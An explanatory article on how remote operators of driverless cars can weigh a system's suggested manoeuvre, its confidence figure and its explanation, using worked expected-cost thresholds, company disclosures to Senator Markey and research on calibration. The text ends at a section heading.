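# How operators of autonomous systems should use a suggested action, its confidence and its explanation

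## What the operator is asked and what the operator can answer

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a person at the controls. Several companies in the United States run taxis, shuttles or lorries on such systems. The systems do most of the driving alone, but occasionally one meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as an oddly placed row of traffic cones, and sends a request to a person, called the operator. People who work with drones, aircraft or medical decision aids are in much the same position, because they have to decide what to do with a machine's proposal.

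Suppose a driverless car has stopped behind a lorry in a narrow street. The lorry has its hazard lights on and nobody in the cab. The car's software plans a path round it that crosses the centre line for thirty metres, and sends this suggestion, with camera images, to an operator in another city. It might also send a confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the suggestion being right, and an explanation, such as a label marking the lorry as parked.

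The operator can respond in three ways. She can approve the suggested path. She can choose another action, such as a wider path or an order to wait until an oncoming van has passed. Or she can do nothing, because she cannot decide, is attending to another car, or never saw the request. The car stands still whether she orders it to wait or does nothing, but an order to wait means that a person has at least looked at the street and judged it. Until she responds, two vehicles block the street.

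### Who the operator is

When the operator sits in the driver's seat, the job depends on the level of driving automation, which SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021) defines on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and corrects it. The driver has to notice problems and cannot count on a request to take over. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over promptly after a "request to intervene", and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to allow this. At Level 4, the system must be able to stop safely by itself, so anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may ignore a prompt to take over.

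A request like the one at the lorry goes to somebody outside the vehicle. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. One person can do both jobs during the same trip, but not at once.

Somebody who supervises several machines must also decide where to look first. SAE International has no separate name for this person, and the closest its standard comes is a list of fleet operations, from dispatching vehicles to managing emergencies and providing remote assistance. Supervising a fleet need not mean watching it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's agents do not monitor any vehicle continuously; about 70 of them are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, and they answer requests as these arrive. An agent who works this way did not see the car approach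 the lorry, and she cannot tell from one camera image whether the lorry pulled up ten seconds ago or has stood there all morning. Waymo's *Fleet response*, a company post of May 2024, describes a partial remedy. Agents can rewind the recorded feeds as well as watch live ones, and they see a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it.

### Advice and control

SAE International's standard defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person at a distance that lets a trip continue when the automated driving system cannot handle an event alone. The standard gives two examples. In one, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks, and the assistant provides a new pathway round them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over; the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

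In the same standard, remote driving means performing part or all of the driving task from a distance in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. The remote driver watches for hazards, responds to them, and has the authority to overrule the automated system. A remote assistant does not have that authority, and the automated system performs the whole driving task even while the assistant is helping.

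Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, disputes that last point in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that an assistant who tells a vehicle the colour of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task and so fills a driver's role, whatever the company calls the job. He suggests that a vehicle that requests help may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds and then return to Level 4.

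J3016 supports both sides. It counts detecting, recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and the assistant recognises an object when identifying the empty bag. But it excludes from remote driving anybody who merely communicates a condition that bears on the driving, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign should be ignored. The comparison is imperfect, because the officer volunteers the information, whereas the assistant is asked for it because the vehicle's software could not settle the matter. Still, J3016 also describes a Level 2 driver as supervising throughout, which an assistant who answers one question and moves on to the next vehicle does not do. Whether the assistant counts as a driver matters for licensing and liability, but it matters less to the person at the screen, since reporting a red light as green is a driver's mistake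 in either case.

Regulators have largely adopted SAE International's vocabulary. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) aligns the state's definitions with it. In Britain, the standards body BSI (2023) adapted the definition of remote assistance and explicitly excluded any immediate safety-critical intervention. Operators should therefore expect questions that can wait some seconds for an answer, not emergencies such as a child running into the road.

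If no good answer comes, the vehicle can fall back on a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped state to which a person or the automated system brings the vehicle to lower the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 the person in the seat decides whether to bring the vehicle to this state, while at Level 4 the system must be able to reach it unaided. The vehicle may leave the active lanes, but stopping in its current lane also qualifies, even though other traffic can still run into it there. The car behind the lorry has stopped but is not yet in this condition, because its software is still performing the driving task and the trip has not ended.

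### How the requests differ

The fullest public account of what companies ask their operators comes from seven companies' replies to US Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent fourteen questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and they replied between 17 February and 26 March. Policy, legal and operations executives signed the replies, knowing that Markey was sceptical and might publish them. All seven companies stress how little the operator does, but their descriptions of the requests operators receive are more useful than these reassurances.

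Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave only an outline. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that a truck sends a trigger in certain scenarios, such as an unusual road closure, and that a specialist replies with information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. Nuro mentioned "limited, structured input" but gave no example.

Motional described a case very similar to the lorry's. When its vehicle meets a problem such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops safely and sends the operator the context and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another path. In Motional's example, the operator suggests two lane changes that take the vehicle into an outer lane and past a blockage, so that it doesn't have to wait for the traffic to clear. These exchanges typically happen while the vehicle is stationary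 or moving very slowly.

Unlike the other companies, May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says that the driving choices its operators suggest or approve may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Such an approval works as a permission, because the vehicle may have found a good path that its ordinary rules forbid, such as one that crosses a line or enters an off-limits space. Waymo's 2024 post describes a similar case, in which an operator guides a car on a blocked, narrow street to make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which the car does not normally do. An operator who receives such a request must judge whether the path is physically clear and whether the situation justifies an exception.

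Waymo's requests are more often questions. A car that encounters an odd arrangement of cones may send the operator a question about which lane they are meant to close. The operator answers with a fact, and the car's software plans its own path. The operator can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path for the software to evaluate. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that the simplest tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and that the system sends each request only to an agent certified for that type.

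Some Waymo requests fall between a question and a proposal. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a January filing that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but that in some cases, such as a blackout, a car may ask a person to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross, and then wait for the reply. The request is a yes-or-no question, but an operator who answers "yes" also approves a manoeuvre, because the car then crosses the junction.

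What a confidence figure would refer to depends on the form of the request. At Motional it would describe a plan, for instance a 70 per cent chance that driving round the lorry is right. With Waymo's cones it would describe a belief, such as a 70 per cent chance that the cones close the left lane. A belief can be correct while the plan based on it is bad. The form also changes what the operator has to contribute. Approving a plan takes one click, and she can rely on the answer already suggested. An open question makes her look at the cones first, though wording such as "is the left lane closed?" already suggests an answer.

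Zoox appears to show its operators the most about what the system is about to do. Its tool displays what the vehicle detects, including sounds, and its planned actions, and the operators respond by assessing the scene or suggesting a path. A displayed plan is not a formal proposal, but the operator can compare it with her own reading of the street. If the screen shows the car preparing to wait behind a lorry that plainly will not move, she can see the mismatch at once.

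Tesla gives its operators the widest powers. They may advise the vehicle, change its path, or issue single commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a system reboot. Remote driving is the last resort. According to Tesla, an operator can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this because an operator can move a badly placed vehicle sooner than a field crew could. Remote control at these speeds can still end in a crash. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* on four further Tesla crash reports to the US road safety regulator, one of which is formally classified as a remote operator collision.

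The other companies rule out remote driving, though Waymo has a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

In all the other arrangements the automated system keeps the last word, and every company told Markey that its vehicles can decline unsafe advice.

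### What the companies have not disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how often their vehicles call on operators, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of these sessions the human input changes the vehicle's driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, records that every company declined to say how often. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility said its figures were confidential and could mislead because there is no common standard. Waymo cited trade secrets. Tesla's letter skipped the question, going from 1(b) to 1(d).

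The senator's staff think the silence hides how autonomous the vehicles really are. Waymo counters that a raw count of requests reveals little, because the car resolves the vast majority of them by itself before an agent answers. Koopman, a critic of the industry's terminology, had earlier made a point that also weighs against treating the count as a measure of danger. He said in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls may be an economic concern for the business, but the safety problem is the confused vehicle that fails to call. He seems right, since a company could cut its request rate by making its cars less likely to request help.

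The more useful number for an operator is the one Markey requested in the second half of his question, the share of proposed plans that operators replace. No company's letter includes it. If operators replaced one plan in fifty, a new operator would have reason to trust the next plan much more than if they replaced one in three. The share would still be an imperfect guide, because operators can approve bad plans and reject good ones.

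Motional wrote that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent by 2026, after its vehicles became better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. It gave no totals, but the change in the mix suggests that cases like the parked lorry are the first to disappear as the software improves, and that an operator's experience of old requests may be a poor guide to new ones.

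Waymo released another figure after a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. The company cautioned that the total includes ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed a person. It still claims confidentiality for the same data in its quarterly reports.

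No federal standard governs remote assistance or requires the companies to publish more, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California has gone further, with revised rules that cover both data collection and remote operation. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing describes them as the most significant update since driverless testing and deployment became legal in the state in 2018.

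There is also no public evidence that operators of these vehicles see a numerical confidence. None of the seven letters mentions one, and neither does Waymo's description of its agents' screens, which covers the camera feeds, the three-dimensional scene and the rewind function. Operators may still see one, since Markey did not ask about it and several companies withheld details of their tools. Waymo's cars may ask for more context even when they can confidently proceed, so a Waymo operator who sees no number would often be wrong to treat a request as a sign that the system is unsure.

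## When to follow, when to choose another action and when to wait

Operators can use a confidence shown on the screen or their own estimate of the chance from camera images in the same way. For each available action, the operator multiplies the cost of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected cost, and she should choose the action for which it is lowest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for software that sorts cases into classes, where one kind of mistake may cost far more than another. The rule works equally well for a person choosing between a suggested path, a detour and a pause.

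Under this rule, low confidence is not in itself a reason to reject a suggestion, because the other actions may be worse. High confidence may not be enough to follow one if a mistake would do great harm and a safer action has few drawbacks. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly 100 per cent certain before they start chemotherapy, because it is so toxic. A doctor who demanded the same certainty in both cases would either leave malaria patients untreated or give chemotherapy to people without cancer.

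### The lorry in numbers

In the earlier example, a car is behind a parked lorry and the suggested path crosses the centre line. Suppose that driving round the lorry brings no loss if the suggestion is right and a loss of 1,000 if it is wrong, for example if a van is coming the other way. The 1,000 is an average over everything that might follow, from two vehicles stuck nose to nose to a head-on crash. A detour through side streets brings a loss of 120 in extra travel time, whatever is beyond the lorry. Waiting brings a loss of 20 and shows whether the suggestion is right, and the car then either passes or takes the detour. These figures are illustrative, and their unit doesn't matter because only the ratios between the losses affect the choice.

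Now suppose the system is 60 per cent confident, and that this is the true chance of the suggestion being right. Following the suggestion at once and driving round has a 40 per cent chance of costing 1,000, so its expected cost is 400. The detour costs 120. Waiting costs 20 plus a 40 per cent chance of the 120 detour, for an expected cost of 68. The operator should wait, even though the suggestion is more likely right than wrong.

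To find the answer at other levels of confidence, write p for the chance that the suggestion is right:

- driving round costs 1,000 × (1 − p)
- the detour costs 120
- waiting costs 20 + 120 × (1 − p)

Waiting and taking the detour have the same expected cost when 120 × (1 − p) = 100, so p is about 17 per cent. Driving round and waiting have the same expected cost when 880 × (1 − p) = 20, so p is about 97.7 per cent. The operator should therefore take the detour when confidence is below about 17 per cent, follow the suggestion and drive round when it is above about 97.7 per cent, and wait in between. At 95 per cent confidence the operator should still wait, because driving round has an expected cost of 50 and waiting only 26.

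If she cannot wait, she only has to compare driving round with the detour. Their expected losses are equal when 1,000 × (1 − p) = 120, so the break-even confidence, at which following the suggestion is as good as the best alternative, falls to 88 per cent. She should therefore follow suggestions with confidence between 88 and 97.7 per cent, even though she should wait in that range when she can.

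The break-even confidence between any two actions is the extra cost of following the suggestion if it is wrong, divided by the sum of that extra cost and the amount saved by following it if it is right. At the lorry, following saves the detour's cost of 120 if the path is good and costs 880 more than the detour if it is bad, so the break-even is 880 ÷ (880 + 120), or 88 per cent. *The threshold model revisited* makes the same comparison for doctors, with treatment in place of following the suggestion and the patient's expected utility in place of cost.

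Medicine has an equivalent of the three ranges. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result between them. Waiting at the lorry is the operator's equivalent of a test. Unlike most medical tests, it often burdens people other than those it protects, because it delays those in the queue behind the car.

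### What waiting buys

The value of waiting depends on what the operator learns from it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if the person used it optimally. At 60 per cent confidence, an operator who has to act immediately does best to take the detour, with a loss of 120. If she knew the truth, she would need the detour only 40 per cent of the time, and her average loss would be 48. Knowing the truth would therefore reduce her expected loss by 72. Waiting reveals the truth and adds a loss of 20, so it is better than acting immediately.

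That value depends on the confidence and is highest, at about 106, at the 88 per cent break-even, because the choice between the street and the detour is closest there. It is lower at 50 per cent, where the operator is most uncertain about the street but fairly clear that she should take the detour.

The assumption that waiting reveals the truth is optimistic. If it reveals nothing, waiting adds 20 and leaves the operator with the same choice, so the total at 60 per cent is 140 and she should take the detour immediately. Doing nothing usually has this result, because nobody is watching for the van and the delay helps only if the car's own software resolves the question.

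Most real waits fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose a minute's wait produces a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, such as a reflection in a shop window of the road beyond the lorry. A favourable clue would raise the chance that the path is good from 60 to about 86 per cent, which is still below the 88 per cent break-even. The operator would take the detour whether the clue was good or bad, so the clue would not help her. If the clue were right 90 per cent of the time, a favourable one would raise the chance to about 93 per cent, which is enough to change her choice. The total expected cost of waiting would then be about 110, slightly better than 120 for the detour. Before she waits, she should ask whether anything she might see would change what she does.

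She may also have to wait more than once. If each wait costs 20 and has a one-in-four chance of settling the question, she should expect to wait four times, at a total cost of 80, for information worth 72. Taking the detour from the start is then slightly better. Waiting is an easy mistake to make here because the cost of each wait looks small.

The penalty for waiting can also rise suddenly, for example from 20 to 200 if an ambulance comes up behind the stopped car. If the detour would clear the street as fast as driving round, waiting no longer makes sense at any level of confidence, because learning the truth reduces the expected penalty by at most about 106. The operator should follow the suggestion when confidence is above 88 per cent and take the detour when it is below.

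The ranges for these and two other variations are as follows. Each row changes only the cost or condition it names.

| Situation at the lorry | Take the detour | Wait | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs 20 and reveals the truth | below 17% | 17% to 97.7% | above 97.7% |
| Waiting costs 60 | below 50% | 50% to 93.2% | above 93.2% |
| Waiting costs 200, with an ambulance behind | below 88% | never | above 88% |
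| Waiting reveals nothing | below 88% | never | above 88% |
| A wrong path costs 5,000 | below 17% | 17% to 99.6% | above 99.6% |

The ambulance can also make a doubtful suggestion the best choice. If the only detour requires the car to reverse slowly towards the ambulance, the cost of the detour might rise from 120 to 600. At 60 per cent confidence, waiting costs 440 and driving round costs 400, so the operator should approve the suggested path even though it has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. But a failed attempt to pass would block the ambulance too. If this raises the cost of a wrong path from 1,000 to 1,500, driving round costs 600 and waiting becomes the best action again. When circumstances change, the operator therefore has to reconsider every cost, not only the one that caught her attention.

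*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator has identified a "pattern" of such interference and has demanded a solution from the cars' makers. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalty will apply to blockages of more than 30 minutes. A patient in a blocked ambulance may be harmed long before then, but a company that counted only its own fines would tell its operators that shorter delays don't matter. When operators decide whether to wait, they should also count the harm to other people.

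### When a suggestion discourages checking

A suggestion also affects how much an operator checks before acting. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which a person receives advice from an AI system, decides how much effort to spend on getting more information, and then acts. It judges the advice only by the quality of the final action, ignoring the effort of checking. This measure suits the operator's case because she saves the effort while people in the street bear the consequences.

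They prove that when the world can be in only two states, advice never lowers the average quality of the final action, provided the person understands the advice and chooses her checks optimally. The lorry example has two states, since the path is either right or wrong. With three states, advice can make the final action worse on average. In their example, a patient has one of three conditions. Treatment helps a great deal in the first, helps a little in the second and does harm in the third. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run a test. Advice can change her beliefs enough that testing no longer seems worthwhile, although the test would have led to better treatment on average.

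Something similar could happen in the street if the operator worries both that the lorry might pull out and that somebody might step from behind it. A label marking the lorry as parked reduces the first worry, but it may also persuade her that a second look at the cameras isn't worth the time, when that look would have shown her the pedestrian. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are on the road. Still, an operator who has been reassured about one worry should be wary of assuming that the others are resolved too.

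### Chow's rule and the system's decision to ask

The system makes a similar choice before it sends a request. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a recognition system that can decline to answer. The penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount, c, for declining. The expected penalty for answering is the chance that the system's best answer is wrong, so the system should decline whenever that chance is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as declining whenever the system's highest probability is at or below 1 − c.

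When waiting is not an option, Chow's rule gives the same break-even as the lorry example. If a wrong path costs 1,000 and a detour costs 120, declining the suggestion costs 0.12 times as much as a mistake, so the confidence threshold for following it is 1 − 0.12, or 88 per cent.

The rule also helps to explain why an operator may receive suggestions that are probably right. Suppose the car's software assigns a penalty of 20 to a request for help and 1,000 to a mistake. It should then ask whenever its confidence is 98 per cent or less, so a suggestion with 90 per cent confidence would reach the operator. The car would ask because the remaining risk of a mistake outweighed the small penalty for asking, so the request would not show that the suggestion was bad.

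Chow's rule is less useful for deciding what the operator should do next, because it assumes that declining ends the matter at a fixed cost. When she waits, the final cost depends on what she finds. In the lorry example, she may still have to pay for the detour after waiting, which is why the upper threshold is 97.7 per cent and not 98.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues also restrict c to less than 0.5, so the system always declines when its best answer is more likely to be wrong than right. An operator can't rely on that restriction, because she may have to follow a suggestion that is probably wrong if her alternatives are nearly as bad as a mistake.

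### When the operator's own plan may be wrong

The detour was a convenient alternative because its cost was certain. Often the operator's alternative is a plan of her own, such as a wider path round the lorry, and this may be wrong too. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, work out the break-even for a person who can either accept a recommendation or solve the task herself. She should accept if the system's confidence is at least

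a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

where a is the chance that her own answer is right, λ is the cost of her effort, and 1 + β is the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one.

In the lorry's units, a right path is worth 1,000 more than a wrong one. Suppose the operator's own paths are right 95 per cent of the time, and drawing one loses 10 units through delay. She should then accept the suggested path if its confidence is at least 94 per cent. As the penalty for a wrong path grows, the delay matters less by comparison and the threshold approaches her own accuracy. The threshold never exceeds her accuracy, so if these are her only two choices, she should not replace a suggestion that is more likely to be right than her own path.

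It is hard for an operator to know her own accuracy. Bansal and colleagues assume that a person is equally accurate in every case, but an operator mostly sees cases that the software found hard, and the same poor light or odd layout may confuse her too. If she judges her accuracy by her good decisions on ordinary streets, she could set the threshold too high.

### Break-even points from drivers' own ratings

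The costs so far have been invented. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, collected ratings from 315 drivers in China that make it possible to calculate a break-even from people's own values. The drivers imagined sitting in a car that drives itself but may ask them to take over. In one task the car reaches a junction where another vehicle may be approaching from a blind spot, and it suggests either "avoid" or "not avoid". Avoiding may prevent a crash, while not avoiding saves time if nothing is coming. The drivers rated each combination of suggestion and response from −10, for an extreme loss, to 10, for an extreme gain. The average ratings were:

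| Driver's choice | System suggests "avoid" | System suggests "not avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The drivers had to assume that the system was always right, so the first column can stand for a junction where a vehicle really is coming, and the second for one where the way is clear. The ratings measure gains, so the best choice is the one with the highest expected rating.

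When the system suggests "avoid", following the suggestion is better than ignoring it by 9.53 points (5.57 + 3.96) if the suggestion is right, and worse by 2.52 points (2.77 − 0.25) if it is wrong. The break-even confidence is therefore 2.52 ÷ (2.52 + 9.53), or about 21 per cent. For "not avoid", the gain and loss are swapped, so the break-even confidence is about 79 per cent. Both results mean that the driver should avoid whenever the chance that a vehicle is coming is above about 21 per cent.

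A driver with these values should therefore follow an "avoid" suggestion at 60 per cent confidence and reject a "not avoid" suggestion at the same confidence. Because she would avoid either way, a system with this level of accuracy is of no use to her at the junction. At 90 per cent, she should follow either suggestion.

This calculation assumes that the system's accuracy equals the chance that this particular suggestion is right. Zhang and colleagues assume the same when they weight the ratings by accuracy, and the assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a vehicle is coming at only 2 junctions in 100, and the system judges 90 per cent of both dangerous and clear junctions correctly. In 1,000 junctions it will suggest "avoid" correctly 18 times and wrongly 98 times. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but an "avoid" suggestion has only about a 16 per cent chance of being right, which is below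 the 21 per cent break-even. The operator needs the chance that the suggestion in front of her is right. She can take this from the system's stated confidence if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system turns out to be right.

The ratings may also be an imperfect measure of how bad each error would be. The same calculation for overtaking a slow vehicle gives a break-even of about 32 per cent for the suggestion "overtake", which means that a driver should sometimes pull out even when the suggestion is more likely to be wrong than right. That break-even seems too low, probably because the questionnaire described an accident while overtaking as very improbable. If the drivers allowed for this in their ratings, weighting the ratings by probability again counts the low risk twice. The collision figures may have a milder form of the same problem. They are better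 evidence that the break-even differs greatly between "avoid" and "not avoid" than that it lies at exactly 21 or 79 per cent.

### No time to calculate

A remote operator doesn't have time to write out this arithmetic while a car blocks the street, but usually has longer than the drivers in two studies had. In a simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took 3.5 seconds on average to decide when they had no time limit. In a second study, their choices fell further short of the best ones when they had only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

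The same objection came up in medicine decades ago. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* describes formal decision analysis as often too complicated and time-consuming for clinical practice, and presents Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds as the remedy. Someone works out the threshold beforehand, so the doctor only has to estimate the probability of the disease and compare it with the threshold.

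The comparison doesn't require an exact probability either. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 80 per cent, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88 or above 96 per cent. In the lorry case, the operator should wait at any confidence between 17 and 97.7 per cent, so she only needs to tell "not sure" from "almost certain" and "almost certainly wrong".

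Rough cost estimates are often good enough as well. At 60 per cent confidence, waiting is the best action as long as a wrong path costs more than 170, whether the true figure is 500 or 5,000. Precision matters near the thresholds. If a wrong path costs 500, the operator should follow the suggestion when she is more than about 95 per cent sure, but if it costs 5,000, she should wait until she is 99.6 per cent sure. Hardly anyone can tell these two levels of confidence apart by looking at a street, so in such cases a company would do better to specify what the operator must see than to give her a number.

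A company could turn the lorry example into a short procedure. The operator approves a path across the centre line only if she can see that the road is clear to the far end of the manoeuvre. If she can't, she waits, as long as something in view is likely to show her soon whether it is clear. If nothing is likely to, or if an emergency vehicle needs the road, she orders the detour. The people who write the procedure do the calculations in advance, so she doesn't have to.

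Any confidence threshold implies a judgement of how bad a crash is compared with a detour, even if nobody has written that judgement down. An operator who takes the detour at 85 per cent confidence and follows the suggestion at 90 is acting as if a wrong path is about 7 to 10 times as bad as the detour. Some people will object to making this comparison, but stating the ratio openly at least lets them challenge it.

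A procedure fails when the situation differs from the one it was written for. The consequences it assumes for each action may no longer hold if an ambulance arrives or the side street is closed. An operator with only a few seconds therefore does better to check these facts than to refine a probability estimate.

The probability may be out of date too. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that a person who decides from a well-calibrated confidence alone does best with a fixed threshold. They prove that this may not hold once she has other information, because a figure that is right on average can be wrong in the cases she finds doubtful. If the screen shows 98 per cent and the operator can see headlights behind the lorry, she should not decide by comparing the 98 with the threshold.

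## What a confidence figure means and when it misleads

An operator who sees a confidence of 98 per cent needs to know what the system is 98 per cent confident of. In the case of the parked lorry, the same request could come with four different figures, depending on what the confidence refers to.

| What the figure describes | At the lorry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An object | The thing ahead is a parked lorry | 99% |
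| Other people's movement | Nobody will enter the path in the next ten seconds | 90% |
| The plan | The car can drive round safely | 87% |
| The choice of action | Driving round scores better than waiting or the detour | 60% |

These numbers are invented but consistent. The path is safe only if the object really is a parked lorry, nobody enters the path and the gap is wide enough. If the chance of a wide enough gap is 98 per cent and the three conditions are independent, the probability that the path is safe is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 87 per cent. The 60 per cent for driving round is instead a share of the 100 per cent that the planner divides among the actions it has compared. If the detour had 20 per cent and a closed side street rules it out, the figure for driving round rises from 60 to 75 per cent, even though the path is no safer.

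The operator should compare her break-even confidence with the chance that the path is safe. If she mistook the 99 per cent for that chance, she would approve the path at once. At 87 per cent, which is below the break-even of 88, she should wait, or take the detour if she cannot wait. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents and robots that use language models, similarly recommends that developers check the figures for different decisions separately, because the consequences of failure differ.

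### Where the number comes from

A neural network that chooses among options gives each one a raw score. Software then turns the scores into percentages, commonly with the formula

p(k) = exp(z(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(j) ÷ T)

where z(k) is the raw score of option k, the sum runs over all the options, and T is a "temperature" that engineers can adjust afterwards. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, use it for language models that pick from a list of answers. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for driving round, 1 for waiting and 0 for the detour. With T at 1, driving round gets about 67 per cent. With T at 2 it gets about 51 per cent, though the network and its order of preference are the same. Nothing in the formula makes either number match how often the system is right. Engineers have to choose T by comparing the percentages with results on cases whose answers they know, a procedure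 called temperature scaling.

Developers can also calculate confidence by counting votes. They put the same question to a group of models, called an ensemble, or to one model many times, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives the probabilities of driving actions from such vote counts, and *LUNA-AD* (2026) adds a second model that estimates whether each answer is correct.

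Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right when they share the same weakness. *UfM* (2026) describes this problem in networks that estimate distance from camera images. If their estimates differ by a metre but are all wrong by tens of metres, the disagreement is far too small to reveal the error. This mismatch occurred when networks suited to indoor scenes estimated distances in forests and streets. Similarly, ten models trained without examples of a lorry with its tail lift down could all suggest a path that hits it.

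### Calibration

In a calibrated system, 70 per cent of all the suggestions marked 70 per cent are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error. As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, an evaluator sorts past decisions into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n(m) ÷ n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

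where n(m) is the number of decisions in bin m, n is the total, acc(m) is the share of the bin that was right, and conf(m) is its average stated confidence. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented decisions.

| Average confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 75% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 0 points | 0.0 |
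| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 9 points | 4.5 |

The expected calibration error is 6.5 percentage points. Comparing the overall averages would make the system look better calibrated, with a gap of only 2.5 points between its mean confidence of 81 per cent and its accuracy of 78.5 per cent. That gap is smaller because underconfidence in the first row partly offsets overconfidence in the last.

The last row matters most to an operator. If she cannot wait at the lorry, she will approve every suggestion marked 95 per cent, because that is above the break-even point of 88 per cent. Only 86 per cent of those suggestions are right, so she would do better to take the detour.

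The measure depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. A low average error can also hide a large error in one bin. For uses where mistakes have serious consequences, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and would be 10 points here.

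A perfectly calibrated confidence figure may still not help the operator tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If 75 per cent of a system's suggestions are right and it marks every one 75 per cent, its calibration error is zero, but right and wrong suggestions get the same figure. A separate measure, AUROC, shows how well the figure distinguishes them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right suggestion gets a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin.

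Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that answer questions about images. They measured each model's calibration error and the AUROC of uncertainty scores computed from its outputs. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, with clear images, DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving questions, had the lowest calibration error, 13.5 points. However, an uncertainty score computed from its outputs had an AUROC of 49 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance level. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, designed for driving, had the highest calibration error on this test, 24 points, but the lowest, 19.1 points, on a second test about objects in street scenes. Gemma4-E4B had the highest error on the second test, 54.7 points.

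These are fairly small models answering quiz questions, and the companies that run driverless cars may have much better confidence figures. Still, the change in Alpamayo's rank shows why an operator can't assume that a system calibrated for one kind of question is calibrated for another.

### KnowNo and sets of options

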